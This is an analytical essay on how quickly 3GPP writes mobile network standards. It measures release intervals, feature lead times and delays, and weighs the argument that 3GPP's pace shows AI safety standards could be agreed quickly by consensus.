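# 3GPP's release schedule as evidence that consensus standards can move quickly

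## What 3GPP is and what its speed is said to show

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) is a group of seven regional and national standards bodies that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Phones and base stations from different manufacturers follow the same specifications, which is why a handset bought in Seoul works in Madrid. 3GPP began in 1998 with the third generation of mobile networks (3G), went on to 4G and 5G, and is now preparing 6G. It issues its specifications in dated sets called releases and finishes a new one roughly every 13 to 24 months.

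3GPP's members decide by consensus, which has a reputation for being slow. Because 3GPP moves quickly anyway, it comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. The argument is that if hundreds of competing companies can agree on something as complex as a mobile network every year or two, then perhaps AI developers, governments and outside experts could agree on safety standards at a similar pace.

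### Standards and the bodies that write them

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines a standard as a commonly agreed way of doing something, such as designing a product or organising information. A technical standard might specify the shape of a connector, the format of a file or the steps of a test. A management standard sets out how an organisation should run, for instance how it should assess a risk and respond when a system fails.

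Some standards arise without agreement, because one firm's design spreads until everybody has to work with it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its own chips. Most standards, though, come from organisations that exist to write them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, lets anyone take part, and industry consortia admit mainly companies. Firms are generally free to ignore these standards, but governments can give a standard some force. For example, the European Union has asked two European standards bodies to write harmonised standards for its AI Act, and a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

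The word "standard" therefore has a broad meaning, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes that people who call for standards in frontier AI safety often don't make clear which type they mean. For an argument about speed, the important distinction is between interoperability standards and safety standards.

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. The USB-C specification, for example, defines the plug and the socket so that one company's charger fits another's laptop, and customers soon complain if a manufacturer departs from it. A safety standard aims to reduce harm, much of which falls on people other than the maker. Mobile telephony has safety standards too. Bruno Galmar, in *Achieving Global AI Governance* (2024), recalls that the early digital networks raised fears about the health effects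 of radio waves from phones and masts, and that safety guidelines and standards followed. A phone that broke an exposure limit would still make calls, and its owner probably wouldn't notice.

### How 3GPP is organised

3GPP is a collaboration among seven Organizational Partners and is not a legal entity, according to the working procedures that took effect in February 2025 (3GPP, 2025). The partners are ARIB and TTC in Japan, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, ETSI in Europe, TSDSI in India and TTA in Korea. Each has recognised authority to publish standards in its own country or region, and each must have a patent policy compatible with those of the others. Together they decide 3GPP's scope and general policy, create or close its technical groups, and hear appeals about procedure.

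Companies do the technical work as Individual Members. To join, a company must first belong to an Organizational Partner and commit to contributing to the work and using the results as far as feasible. Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong (2024), in *Understanding the Difference Between Participants and Contributors in a Standard-Development Process*, counted 848 memberships in September 2023. Because a multinational can join through several partners, these represented about 550 separate members, up from about 250 in 2011. Network operators, universities and government agencies are the most common types of member, and makers of equipment, chips, cars and satellites also belong.

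Trade associations take part in 3GPP separately, as Market Representation Partners. One of the six is the GSM Association, which represents mobile operators. These partners advise on market demand for services and features, but have no authority to publish standards within 3GPP's field.

A Project Co-ordination Group, which meets at least twice a year, brings together the partners and the heads of the technical groups. It sets the overall timetable and gives final approval to new work items, the approved tasks that make up a release. Three Technical Specification Groups work under it. One handles the radio link between phone and mast, another handles the core network and terminals, and the third handles services, overall system architecture and coordination among the three. They meet every quarter to approve what their working groups have prepared. All 16 working groups met in Maastricht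 for a week in August 2024, where 3GPP counted over 1,900 experts.

A new function normally passes through three overlapping stages: service requirements, then system architecture, then detailed protocols (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, *6G as It Is Actually Being Built*, 2026). At every stage, members submit documents, called contributions, for discussion or decision. They have written almost a million of them since work on 5G began. Casaccia and colleagues found that six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) wrote 54 percent of the contributions from 2016 onward, while more than 300 members wrote none. All three authors work for Qualcomm, which gains from the impression that a few firms do most of the work, but the figures come from a database of 3GPP documents.

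3GPP states that its output has "no legal standing" in itself. Once a release is frozen, its specifications normally receive only corrections, and the Organizational Partners transpose them, or republish them in their own series of standards. A 3GPP specification then becomes a European standard at ETSI and a Chinese one at CCSA.

3GPP is relevant to AI safety as an example of how to write standards. Its own work on AI is a separate subject and concerns AI inside mobile networks, for tasks such as steering radio beams. Ngo and colleagues report that 3GPP's standards cover collecting data, delivering models to devices, monitoring how they perform and letting the network operator keep control, but not the AI models themselves. Juan Montojo, a member of the project, likewise told a conference that 3GPP had no plans to specify models.

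### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument from 3GPP to AI runs as follows.

1. 3GPP decides by consensus.
2. 3GPP is fast.
3. Its speed comes from identifiable institutional features.
4. Those features can be reproduced for AI safety standards.

Among standards bodies, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by an important part of those concerned. It need not be unanimous. 3GPP would be a poor example of consensus if votes, or the threat of votes, settled the questions its members fought over. It would also be a less interesting example if half a dozen firms reached the agreements and everybody else went along. Some companies write far more contributions than others, but this is only weak evidence that a few firms decide, because a company that writes nothing can still object in the meeting.

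3GPP's speed can be measured by its release interval, the time between the end of one release and the end of the next, or by its lead time, the time a single feature takes from first formal study to finished specification. The two can differ widely because 3GPP works on several releases in parallel. If every feature took four years and a new batch started every eighteen months, a finished batch would still appear every eighteen months. Long lead times would therefore count against the claim that 3GPP is fast, as would specifications that met their dates only because engineers left mistakes to be corrected later.

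Stoppages also matter in judging speed, and work on mobile standards has had at least one serious one. In the late 1990s ETSI chose a 3G radio technology that Ericsson and Nokia sponsored. Qualcomm, which held important patents on the underlying method, threatened to withhold them unless the Europeans made the new system compatible with an older one that Qualcomm favoured. According to Hjelm, in *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*, the quarrel halted work on the 3G radio standards. It is weak evidence about 3GPP's ordinary pace, because it began in ETSI and concerned patent rights, which engineering discussion could not settle. But it shows how much a consensus process depends on its largest participants wanting an outcome.

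3GPP's speed may come from how it is organized, from its members' shared commercial need, or from both. Another institution could copy its fixed dates, parallel releases and permanent support staff, but could not create a shared commercial need by adopting rules. The chair of 3GPP's radio group, writing in Nokia's *5G Standards leadership*, credited the early arrival of 5G both to faster standards work and to the industry's unanimous commitment to a single global system. The same chair recalled that in the 1990s people could not take their phones across the Atlantic or to Asia. An industry that remembered this problem might have moved quickly under quite different procedures. If bodies with 3GPP's procedures but without its commercial pressure turn out to be slow, that would be strong evidence against the institutional explanation.

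There is some evidence, though, that the choice of institution matters. Mueller and Yoo describe how Tim Berners-Lee and several early browser developers, tired of the IETF's pace in the mid-1990s, left to found the World Wide Web Consortium, which successfully standardised the web. The institution changed while the technology and many of the interests stayed the same. But this is a single episode, and the people who left may have been the ones who already agreed with one another.

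The inference from 3GPP to AI safety standards is the most open to challenge. Firms largely adopt interoperability standards without being pushed. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards for AI, concede that other AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, will cost firms money without any immediate benefit. Firms' reluctance may not be the only obstacle. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) attributes the slow emergence of AI standards to the lack of an agreed definition of AI on which to build measures, and to technology that changes quickly and varies from one application to the next. Setting a deadline does not provide a missing method of measurement. Mobile networks also change quickly, but 3GPP's members decide together much of what the next system will be, whereas a body writing AI safety standards would have to keep up with systems that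 individual companies design on their own. The case for reproducing 3GPP's features would be stronger if they also worked for standards that firms have little commercial reason to adopt, which 3GPP's own security specifications could help test.

Which premises must hold depends on the conclusion. The weak claim, that consensus is not always slow, needs only the first two, and one genuine example is enough to establish it. The strong claim, that AI safety standards could be written as fast as 3GPP's releases, needs all four. Evidence about release dates, however impressive, supports the weak claim but does little to support the strong one.

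A more modest claim between them is that some of 3GPP's practices would speed up AI safety standards. This claim is probably more useful to anyone designing a standards body. It requires only that particular practices save time for reasons that also apply to AI, even if AI can't match the pace of mobile networks, so it has to be argued practice by practice.

### Who has drawn on 3GPP for AI

Galmar comes closest to proposing 3GPP as a model outright. Now an associate professor in Taiwan, he worked on 3G phones as a junior engineer from 2003 to 2005, and his job included reading 3GPP specifications. In October 2024 he took part in an event in Seoul that gathered ideas for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, and he presented French plans for a worldwide organisation that would define AI standards. In his article, he asks why governments should not follow 3GPP's example if the aim is to deploy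 AI across the world as mobile telephony was. He suggests that 3GPP's Organizational Partners could take the lead on specific technical standards, but notes that a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission already writes some for AI.

His case rests on 3GPP's reach and has little to do with its speed. He credits 3GPP with having "successfully imposed and regulated a new technology at the worldwide level", which overstates its powers, because 3GPP cannot impose anything. Its specifications spread because operators and manufacturers wanted a common system. An AI body modeled on 3GPP would also depend on willing adopters.

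Galmar also raises an objection to his own proposal. He writes that the engineers who standardised mobile telephony did not seriously consider the social problems it might bring, and that he now sees addictive phone use among his students that did not exist fifteen years earlier. He does not remember reading any document that assessed such risks. This is one engineer's recollection, and much of what makes a phone hard to put down is in apps that 3GPP never specified. Galmar himself assigns responsibility to governments, service providers and civil society as well as the industry. Still, his worry about the model is reasonable, because a body that takes its requirements from the market, with little input from civil society, may never consider harms that its members do not bear. He also expects that dealing fully with AI's risks could slow its deployment, which would mean that the mobile rollout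 went smoothly partly because nobody raised such questions.

Mueller and Yoo make a broader case, citing mobile networks, the internet and encryption as technologies that standards already govern. They argue that private standards bodies can move faster than regulators because they face fewer compulsory steps and because their participants see new developments first. They point out that EU officials spent more than a year drafting rules for single-purpose AI systems and then had to rework them after ChatGPT appeared. But this example compares standards-setting with legislation, and a standards body could be much faster than a parliament and still much slower than 3GPP.

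They are also wary of haste. Short comment periods and quick majority votes save time but disadvantage participants with few resources, and standards written before anyone knows what works may give only an illusion of safety. They accept that AI systems need global uniformity less than networks do, which removes one of the pressures that hold 3GPP together. They mention 3GPP by name as a warning about state influence, citing a Wall Street Journal report on a leadership election with a candidate from Huawei, in which delegates from other Chinese companies were expected to capture proof of how they had voted.

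Other writers who draw on history for lessons about AI standards have mostly chosen different cases. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) use an earlier telecommunications case, the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, where delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards before incompatible systems had taken hold. Their lesson is about starting early rather than working fast. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the IETF with the Agentic AI Foundation, a body that develops protocols for AI agents. Those protocols let software from different makers work together, so they resemble 3GPP's output more than a safety standard does.

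Narayanan and colleagues drew on workshops about banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable building and medical devices. These fields are closer in purpose to AI safety than mobile networks are, because their standards exist largely to prevent harm. They report a full timetable only for workplace safety in the United States, where a new federal rule passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. Those rules bind employers by law, so the figure is not a fair measure of how quickly a voluntary consensus body could work.

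## How fast 3GPP is, measured three ways

3GPP finishes a release every year or two. A feature takes longer, roughly two to four years from first study to finished specification, and a new generation of mobile network arrives about once a decade. People who call 3GPP fast usually cite the release interval, the shortest of the three and the easiest to look up.

### The interval between releases

The specifications for GSM, the second-generation mobile system, came out in annual releases from 1996 to 1999, according to School of Specs' *3GPP 21.900 v20.0.0*, a copy of 3GPP's working methods. 3GPP stopped issuing yearly releases after Release 99, its first 3G release, according to O'Reilly's *LTE for UMTS*.

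The table below gives the end date of each release since then, which is when its detailed protocols become stable. The dates for Releases 15 to 20 are on 3GPP's *Releases* page. In June 2026, 3GPP's technical groups agreed on the date for Release 21. Intervals are in calendar months.

| Release | End date | Months since previous release | First release of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Early 2000 | – | 3G |
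| 4 | June 2001 | 15 to 17 | |
| 5 | September 2002 | 15 | |
| 6 | September 2005 | 36 | |
| 7 | March 2008 | 30 | |
| 8 | March 2009 | 12 | 4G |
| 9 | March 2010 | 12 | |
| 10 | June 2011 | 15 | |
| 11 | March 2013 | 21 | |
| 12 | March 2015 | 24 | |
| 13 | March 2016 | 12 | |
| 14 | June 2017 | 15 | |
| 15 | June 2019 | 24 | 5G |
| 16 | July 2020 | 13 | |
| 17 | June 2022 | 23 | |
| 18 | June 2024 | 24 | |
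| 19 | December 2025 | 18 | |
| 20 | June 2027 (planned) | 18 | |
| 21 | March 2029 (planned) | 21 | 6G |

The fifteen intervals between Release 4 and Release 19 average just under 20 months, with a median of 18. The longest came early, when Release 6 ended three years after Release 5, and Release 7 ended two and a half years after that. Since March 2008 no interval has exceeded 24 months, and the average has been just under 18. 3GPP's reputation for regular output is therefore based on its record since 2008. 3GPP also worked by consensus before then, so consensus alone can't explain the later pace.

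Some of these figures depend on which date counts as the end of a release. O'Reilly dates the early releases by when their functions were complete, which was up to nine months before the official end. By those dates, the two long gaps are still long, at 33 and 30 months, but the gap between Releases 7 and 8 grows from 12 months to about 18.

Release 15 is hard to date because 3GPP delivered it in three parts. Bertenyi (2018), in *RAN adjusts schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specifications*, explained that the first part covered 5G radio attached to existing 4G networks, and 3GPP froze its message definitions in March 2018. That was nine months after Release 14 ended, so companies building the first 5G networks did not wait the full 24 months between the ends of the two releases. However, 5G PPP's *3GPP Plenary 86* (2019) reported that 3GPP closed its main 5G radio task in December 2019, once the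 performance requirements were complete. That was six months after Release 15 officially ended.

3GPP calls the end dates "indicative only". It expects a considerable number of corrections for at least two years afterwards, and specifications for testing equipment may arrive even later. With releases ending two years or less apart, engineers are usually still correcting one when the next ends.

### Delays

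3GPP's technical groups approve work at quarterly meetings, so missing a date usually delays work by at least three months. When 3GPP froze Release 8 in December 2008, it extended the deadline for parts of the new 4G core network to March 2009. According to 3G4G Blog (2008), a 3GPP official said such extensions were common and Release 7 had also received one.

Ten years later, work on 5G delayed two releases. In December 2018, 3GPP postponed the last part of Release 15 by three months and moved the freeze of Release 16 from December 2019 to March 2020. Fierce Network's *3GPP decides to delay Release 16 by three months* linked the decision to the workload from Release 15 and the volume of change requests, formal proposals to change existing specifications.

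The pandemic caused a longer delay. 3GPP moved its meetings online in February 2020, and Telecompaper's *3GPP delays next 5G standards by 3 months* (2020) reports that in March it gave the groups until June to finish Release 16's features. It had already set aside the months to June for writing the machine-readable definitions of messages between devices and the network. By doing both jobs at once, it delayed the final meeting by only two weeks, which is why the table shows July. 3GPP's *Progress in TSG SA (Post SA#87-e)* (2020) explains that it had to meet a deadline for its 5G submission to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets the requirements for each mobile generation.

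3GPP postponed Release 17 by nine months without changing its planned content. It had planned to finish the release in September 2021, 15 months after Release 16. In March 2020 it moved the date to December 2021, and that December it moved it again, to June 2022. 3GPP's *Release 17 timeline agreed* explained the second delay by saying that delegates working remotely needed more time and that traffic in the busiest groups could peak at over 1,000 emails a day.

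The new schedule assumed that delegates would meet in person again in the second half of 2021. They did not meet until June 2022, yet 3GPP kept the June date, partly by accepting unfinished work. *3GPP RAN Plenary Debrief June 2022* (van der Veen, 2022) reports that 17 tasks still had extensions at that meeting and that the frozen specifications were "not fully implementable". Delegates told each other that meeting in person was much more effective. The nine-month delay supports their view somewhat, since 3GPP's membership and commercial interests had hardly changed, but the pandemic also disrupted work in many other ways.

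3GPP also moved the end of Release 18 back by three months, from March to June 2024, according to van der Veen (2022) in *Summary Report from 3GPP plenaries (mainly RAN) #98e*. The schedule has been steadier since. Release 19 reached its functional freeze in September 2025, the target 3GPP (2025) gave in June. Release 20 was on schedule in June 2026, according to Lipford (2026) in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*, although the deadline for one complex function for monitoring emergencies remotely was extended to June 2027.

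These delays are small compared with the three-year gap of the early 2000s, but they mean that a planned date, including Release 21's, could easily move by a quarter or more.

### How long a feature takes

The 6G radio link is the largest feature now in progress. 3GPP's radio groups began studying it in June 2025 and should finish the study in June 2027. In this phase, they compare ways of encoding and sending data and report which are feasible. Ngo and colleagues date the writing of the specifications from March 2027 to December 2028, so the two phases overlap by three months. The message definitions follow in March 2029, 45 months after the start of the study.

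The lead time depends on what counts as the start. *Rel-20 Planning and Progress in TSG SA* (Jain, 2024) reports that a separate study of what services 6G should provide was already under way by December 2024. Measured from then, the lead time for 6G as a whole is at least 51 months.

The end date is also still a plan. When 3GPP fixed the Release 21 timetable in June 2026, it had not decided how operators would migrate from 5G to 6G. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) reported that the chair of the radio group said "no decisions were possible" and hoped for input in September. Vodafone warned that a September decision would work only if members stopped putting off choices that affected hardware. By Lipford's account, the radio study was then about 39 percent complete, with half of its time gone. Such percentages are rough, and the study was meeting its interim milestones,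 but the schedule has little slack.

5G took a similar amount of time. 3GPP began studying the 5G radio in 2015 and ended Release 15 in June 2019, three and a half to four and a half years later. The first part of 5G came sooner, in March 2018, because it relied on 4G for the rest of the network. 3GPP plans to deliver the first 6G specifications all at once, with no early part.

Smaller features take less time. For example, Release 17 added 5G support for reduced-capability devices, such as industrial sensors and wearables, which are simpler and cheaper than phones. 3GPP approved the release's content in December 2019, studied these devices during 2020 and completed the core specifications in June 2022. That took at most 30 months, or about 21 without the nine months that the pandemic added to the release. One example can't show what is typical, but even this fairly small feature took longer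 than the 23 months between Releases 16 and 17.

Many features are developed over several releases. One is integrated sensing, which uses a mobile network's radio signals to detect the position and speed of objects. In Release 19, the radio groups only modelled how such signals would travel. The group responsible for network interfaces did not finish its study and start specification work until June 2026, during Release 20. Dividing a feature this way gives members something to build on earlier, but it makes the length of a single release a poor measure of how long the feature took.

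### A new generation every ten years

The first 4G release came about nine years after the first 3G release. 5G followed ten years and three months later, and 6G should follow 5G after nine years and nine months. The ITU's calendar helps keep this rhythm. The ITU expects 6G technology proposals around early 2029, and 3GPP set the dates for Release 21 to match.

The ten-year cycle is a poor measure of how quickly 3GPP can write standards, because the writing takes up less than half of it. Operators need years of use from a network before they replace it. Ngo and colleagues see evidence of this in the early choices for 6G, which reuse 5G's mast sites and much of its spectrum. They interpret the reuse as a constraint that comes from building on equipment operators are still paying off. Between generations, 3GPP mostly extends a system that already works, which is probably easier than designing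 one from scratch.

### How slow projects produce frequent releases

3GPP can finish a release about every 18 months because it starts each one well before the previous one ends. The next table compares the time between releases with the time from when a release's service requirements are frozen to when the release ends.

| Release | Requirements frozen | Release ends | Months of work after requirements | Months since previous release |
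|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | December 2018 | July 2020 | 19 | 13 |
| 17 | December 2019 | June 2022 | 30 | 23 |
| 18 | December 2021 | June 2024 | 30 | 24 |
| 20 | June 2025 | June 2027 (planned) | 24 | 18 |
| 21 | March 2027 (planned) | March 2029 (planned) | 24 | 21 |

In every row, the work lasts longer than the interval. For Releases 16, 17, 18 and 20, 3GPP froze the requirements six or seven months before the previous release ended. It plans to freeze the requirements for Release 21 three months before Release 20 ends. The group that writes requirements finishes its part and moves on to the next release while the groups that write protocols are still completing the current one.

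By Little's law, if each release takes a time *T* and *N* releases are in progress on average, 3GPP finishes one every *T*/*N*. Work on Release 20's requirements was under way in December 2024, a year before Release 19 ended, so Release 20 will take at least 30 months. To finish a release of that length every 18 months, 3GPP must have about 1.7 in progress on average. If it worked on one release at a time, each would take just as long, but it would finish one only every 30 months.

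The interval between releases depends little on how long any one project takes. The 6G radio work, the largest project, will take 45 months. In that time 3GPP will have finished Releases 19 and 20, neither of which will contain a 6G specification, so the release dates alone don't show how long the 6G work takes.

Each release also contains many parallel projects, and this volume is the main reason 3GPP's output is impressive. In April 2026, the groups working on architecture, security, media, management and applications had 68 studies and 76 specification tasks in the 5G part of Release 20 alone, according to *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026).

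Releases can overlap only so much because the same experts often work on successive ones. In 2021, 3GPP decided that full work on Release 18 could begin only after Release 17 reached its functional freeze in March 2022, according to 3GPP's *Rel-17 a Priority as F2F time proves elusive*. A delay in one release can therefore delay the next. In 2025, the groups were again under pressure to limit extensions to Release 19 because Release 20 was starting, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze*. Release 20's own capacity is split roughly equally between 5G and the 6G studies. Starting more releases in parallel would not raise output unless members sent more people.

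### Comparing 3GPP with ISO

ISO normally gives a committee 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. An older version of ISO's planning guide allowed two years on the accelerated track and three by default, and committees could shorten the maximum time set for each stage. A three-year ISO project looks twice as slow next to 3GPP's usual interval of about 18 months.

That comparison sets the time ISO takes to produce one document against the time between 3GPP releases. The ISO figure is a lead time, so the right comparison is with 3GPP's lead times. 3GPP's work on reduced-capability devices took up to 30 months, which is within ISO's range, and its 6G radio link will take longer than ISO's slowest normal track.

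Even this comparison is slightly unfair to 3GPP, because ISO counts from when members approve a project and leaves out earlier exploration. Without the study phase, the 6G radio specifications should take 24 months, from March 2027 to March 2029, the same as ISO's middle track. They are also part of a far larger job, since many groups must write 6G specifications that work together, while an ISO committee can often finish its document without waiting for others. But the ISO and 6G figures are both targets, which real projects may overrun. Of these examples, only the reduced-capability figure is for completed work.

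Comparing the two bodies by frequency of output would also be misleading, because ISO has many committees and publishes new standards every month, which would make it look faster than 3GPP. 3GPP's release interval is more informative than that, because all the specifications in a release have to fit together. Few organisations update something so large and interdependent every year or two. But that is different from writing a single standard quickly, and the time 3GPP takes to do that looks much like ISO's normal timetable.

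### What "fast" can mean

For somebody with a new problem to solve, the useful measure is the time from noticing the problem to having a specification, including the wait for a place in a release. 3GPP approved the main content of Release 17 in December 2019 and that of Release 18 in December 2021. A company with a proposal ready in November 2019 could have had a finished specification 31 months later, in June 2022. A company with one ready in January 2020 might have had to wait 53 months, until Release 18 ended in June 2024. The pandemic accounts for only part of that time. These waits apply mainly to substantial new features, since small improvements can enter a release after its main content is approved.

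The argument's second premise, that 3GPP is fast, is therefore true in a limited sense. Since 2008, 3GPP has produced large, consistent sets of specifications at least every two years, and members can plan around the dates. A company that misses one release knows roughly when the next will come, which may make it easier to postpone a disputed feature than to delay everything else. But a substantial new feature still takes two to four years, which is a long time in a field such as AI, where the technology changes within months. A safety standards body that copied 3GPP's overlapping releases could publish more often without finishing its first standard any sooner.

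## How a release is finished on its date

3GPP keeps to its release dates mainly by letting the content vary. It sets the date first, and a feature that isn't ready in time normally moves to the next release. This works because 3GPP divides a release into many separately approved projects, so one can drop out without delaying the rest. It also works because a release can count as finished before all its errors are fixed, and engineers go on correcting it for years afterward.

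### From proposal to specification

For example, 3GPP is still studying the 6G radio link, but has set dates for all the remaining steps in the process.

A large feature usually begins as a study item, a project to find out whether an idea is feasible and what it would involve. Before the 6G study began, the radio groups listed the choices that would most affect hardware or overall design and aimed to settle them by June 2026. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* reports that by then they had chosen the waveforms, the basic forms of radio signal that carry data. They had also agreed to reuse most of 5G's error-correcting codes, which probably left them less to study.

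Other proposals were still undecided. Under one, base stations would wait longer between the signals that phones use to find them. A base station could then switch off parts of its radio between signals, for example at night when few phones are nearby, and save a lot of energy.

Members need a work item to turn a study's results into specifications. 3GPP's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2020) requires a proposal for one to define the scope, estimate the schedule and name a rapporteur, who manages the work. At least four members must support the proposal and be willing to take part. Four is a small number in an organisation with about 550 separate members, but the rule keeps a company from taking up meeting time with an idea that nobody else will work on.

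Substantial work on an item can start only after one of the three Technical Specification Groups approves it. The Project Co-ordination Group then adopts the item unless a member or partner raises a substantial objection by the end of the following month. Qualcomm (2026) gives March 2027 as the approval date for the 6G radio work item. The analyst Guy Daniels, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, says part of that approval will be a placeholder. Several groups will settle the details of their share three months later, while the group responsible for the radio signal is already at work, an overlap Daniels describes as deliberate.

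3GPP took its three stages of specification from the ITU. Stage 1 describes a service from the user's point of view. Stage 2 sets out the architecture, meaning which parts of the network do what and what information they exchange. Stage 3 defines the protocols in enough detail for engineers to build them. If 3GPP adopted the energy-saving idea, stage 2 might establish which part of the network decides when a base station sleeps, and stage 3 would fix the timing of the signals and the message that tells phones about it. Specifications for testing equipment follow.

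While a specification is a draft, its rapporteur edits it as the working group directs. When the group judges the text to be at least 60 percent stable, it shows the draft to its Technical Specification Group, and at 80 percent it asks for approval. 3GPP admits that these percentages are subjective. Approval puts the specification under change control, after which anyone who wants to change it must submit a change request with the exact new wording, the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. The Technical Specification Group should accept or reject each request whole, so a request should cover only one topic.

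Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, write that manufacturers can typically begin developing products around the time of this approval. Up to a fifth of the work on a specification may remain at that point.

3GPP freezes a release in steps, which gives the engineers working on each stage a fairly stable base. The steps for Release 21, the first 6G release, are as follows.

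| What 3GPP freezes | What it covers | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Service requirements | March 2027 |
| Stage 2 | Architecture | June 2028, with 80 percent due by March 2028 |
| Physical layer | The radio signal itself | September 2028 |
| Stage 3 | Protocols | December 2028 |
| Machine-readable definitions | Exact format of messages and software interfaces | March 2029 |

The 80 percent checkpoint gives the groups three months' warning if the architecture is running late. Release 20 has a similar checkpoint, according to Jain and Chen.

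The last freeze covers files that software can read directly. One set uses ASN.1 notation to list the fields in each message between a phone and the network. Another uses the OpenAPI format to describe how programs in the core network request services from one another. 3GPP freezes these files last because a late change to a function can alter the messages it needs. Ericsson expects 3GPP to spend the final quarter of the 6G work extensively reviewing and correcting them.

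Some of the checking is mechanical. Before a Technical Specification Group approves changes to OpenAPI files, the rapporteur or 3GPP's support staff make the changes in a trial copy and check that the syntax is still correct. This catches errors such as a missing bracket, but it can't show whether two companies' products will work together.

### Moving features instead of dates

Under the 3GPP working methods, groups should keep to the freeze date for each stage as far as possible, even if some planned features have to wait for the next release. Late test specifications do not hold up a freeze. Groups may delay a freeze only if so many important features are late that the release would contain little new. The current version of the working methods, excerpted in What the Spec's *Introduction of features into Releases*, has the same rule.

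The rule is a strong default, but 3GPP broke it when it postponed Release 17 during the pandemic. Nearly all the work had slowed at the same time, so cutting a few features would not have solved the problem.

Removing features to finish a release on time works well when the features are optional. 3GPP's working methods describe a feature as a more or less self-contained extra, which operators and manufacturers can adopt or ignore for commercial reasons. A release without one such feature still describes a working network. In the first 6G release, the groups can drop extras such as the energy-saving idea, but not the core of the system, because a 6G release without a 6G radio link would be pointless. The working methods also give a new radio interface as an example of work so complex that it may span several releases, so fixed dates are hardest to keep for the largest projects.

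The revision history of the working methods gives some evidence about whether these rules caused the steadier schedule after 2008. In June 2004, 3GPP added a rule on setting target dates for releases. In December 2008, it added target dates for freezing each stage, on the recommendation of a group the Organizational Partners had formed to consider improvements.

The 2004 rule wasn't enough, because it was in force throughout the 30 months between Releases 6 and 7. No interval since the 2008 change has exceeded 24 months, which fits the view that dates for each stage helped. However, Release 8 came only 12 months after Release 7, and most of that time had passed before the change, so the improvement had begun earlier. The new text may partly have recorded what the groups were already doing.

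#### What happens to late work

When a feature is going to miss the freeze, the group responsible can abandon the unfinished part or move it to a later release, provided that part isn't vital. The group may then have to remove text already in the specifications so that no half-finished function remains. If the work needs only a few more months, the group can instead submit an exception sheet asking for more time, generally no more than two quarterly meetings. The group must explain the request and promise to give the work high priority.

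Exceptions let 3GPP keep the official date while some work continues past it, as happened with the 17 tasks still open at the end of Release 17. A list of release dates therefore makes 3GPP look somewhat more punctual than it is.

Under its working procedures, 3GPP must consider stopping any work item that has made no progress for a set period, typically six months, for instance because nobody is contributing to it. If the Technical Specification Group proposes to stop the item, the Project Co-ordination Group does so unless a member raises a substantial objection. An item that everyone has lost interest in can therefore end without a dispute.

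3GPP can also save time by specifying less. At the start of a work item, its groups should consider how much they can leave open. For 6G, for example, 3GPP will only outline the link between a base station's processing equipment and its radio unit. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies connections inside the radio network, will supply the details. Ericsson says the alliance's 6G specifications could come three to six months after 3GPP's. An operator that wants to buy the two parts from different manufacturers will need both sets of specifications.

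#### Why a missed release is bearable

3GPP can add new functions only to a release it has not frozen. If it kept adding them to a frozen release, two products built to that release at different times might not work together. Companies that want a new feature sooner can use early implementation, which puts the feature into equipment based on an older release. A Technical Specification Group can select a suitable feature, and engineers then write a guide to building it in, without changing the text of the older release.

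3GPP works on several releases in parallel, so a feature that misses one can move to a later one. The groups should propose dates for the next release when they freeze stage 2 of the current one, months before anyone knows exactly which features will be late. Work is carried over so often that 3GPP calls the official start date of a release "somewhat approximate", since some of its work items began under the previous one. Members probably accept a postponement more readily when they know the next date, although a delay of 18 months or more is still costly for a company that planned a product around the feature.

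### Corrections after the freeze

3GPP sorts change requests into categories by purpose, and a freeze restricts which categories 3GPP accepts. The table shows the rules alongside figures from Baron and colleagues, who analysed 152,854 change requests from 1994 to 2012. About 4 percent of those requests had no recorded category.

| Category | Purpose | After a freeze | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
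| F | Correct an error or ambiguity | Only if essential | 58% |
| A | Repeat a change from an earlier release in a later one | Only if the original change qualifies | 18% |
| B | Add or remove a feature | Normally only to make specifications agree | 16% |
| C | Change how an existing feature works | Normally only to make specifications agree | 4% |
| D | Improve wording or layout | No | 1% |

Category F, which Baron and colleagues call "essential corrections", accounts for more than half of the total. Many category A requests copy corrections into later releases. Without these copies, category F's share rises to about 70 percent.

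These figures show that correction is a large and routine part of 3GPP's work, but not that most of the work is repairing finished releases. Change control starts when a specification is about 80 percent complete, so many of the corrections were to text that engineers were still writing. The data also count revised versions of the same request separately and include requests that members withdrew. New features often arrive in entirely new specifications, which go through approval without a change request. The data also don't measure how many errors remain after a freeze.

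More direct evidence comes from the June 2026 meeting of the group responsible for services and architecture, covered in What the Spec's *What SA#112 decided*. Members brought 487 change requests for Release 20, which was still in progress, and 143 for Release 19, which had ended six months earlier. They also brought 36 for Release 18, two years after it ended, and 7 for Release 17, four years after it ended.

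About 28 percent of the requests concerned releases that had already ended, though some were probably copies of the same correction. The numbers fit 3GPP's expectation of considerable corrections for at least two years, and they suggest few are requested after four. But the numbers come from only one meeting of one of the three Technical Specification Groups, and the releases differ in size.

Parallel releases add work. When engineers find a fault in an old release, they must check whether later ones contain it and write a separate change request for each release that needs the fix. In a frozen release, they should correct a fault only if it affects a common situation and causes serious trouble. A lesser error can stay in the old release while engineers fix it in newer ones.

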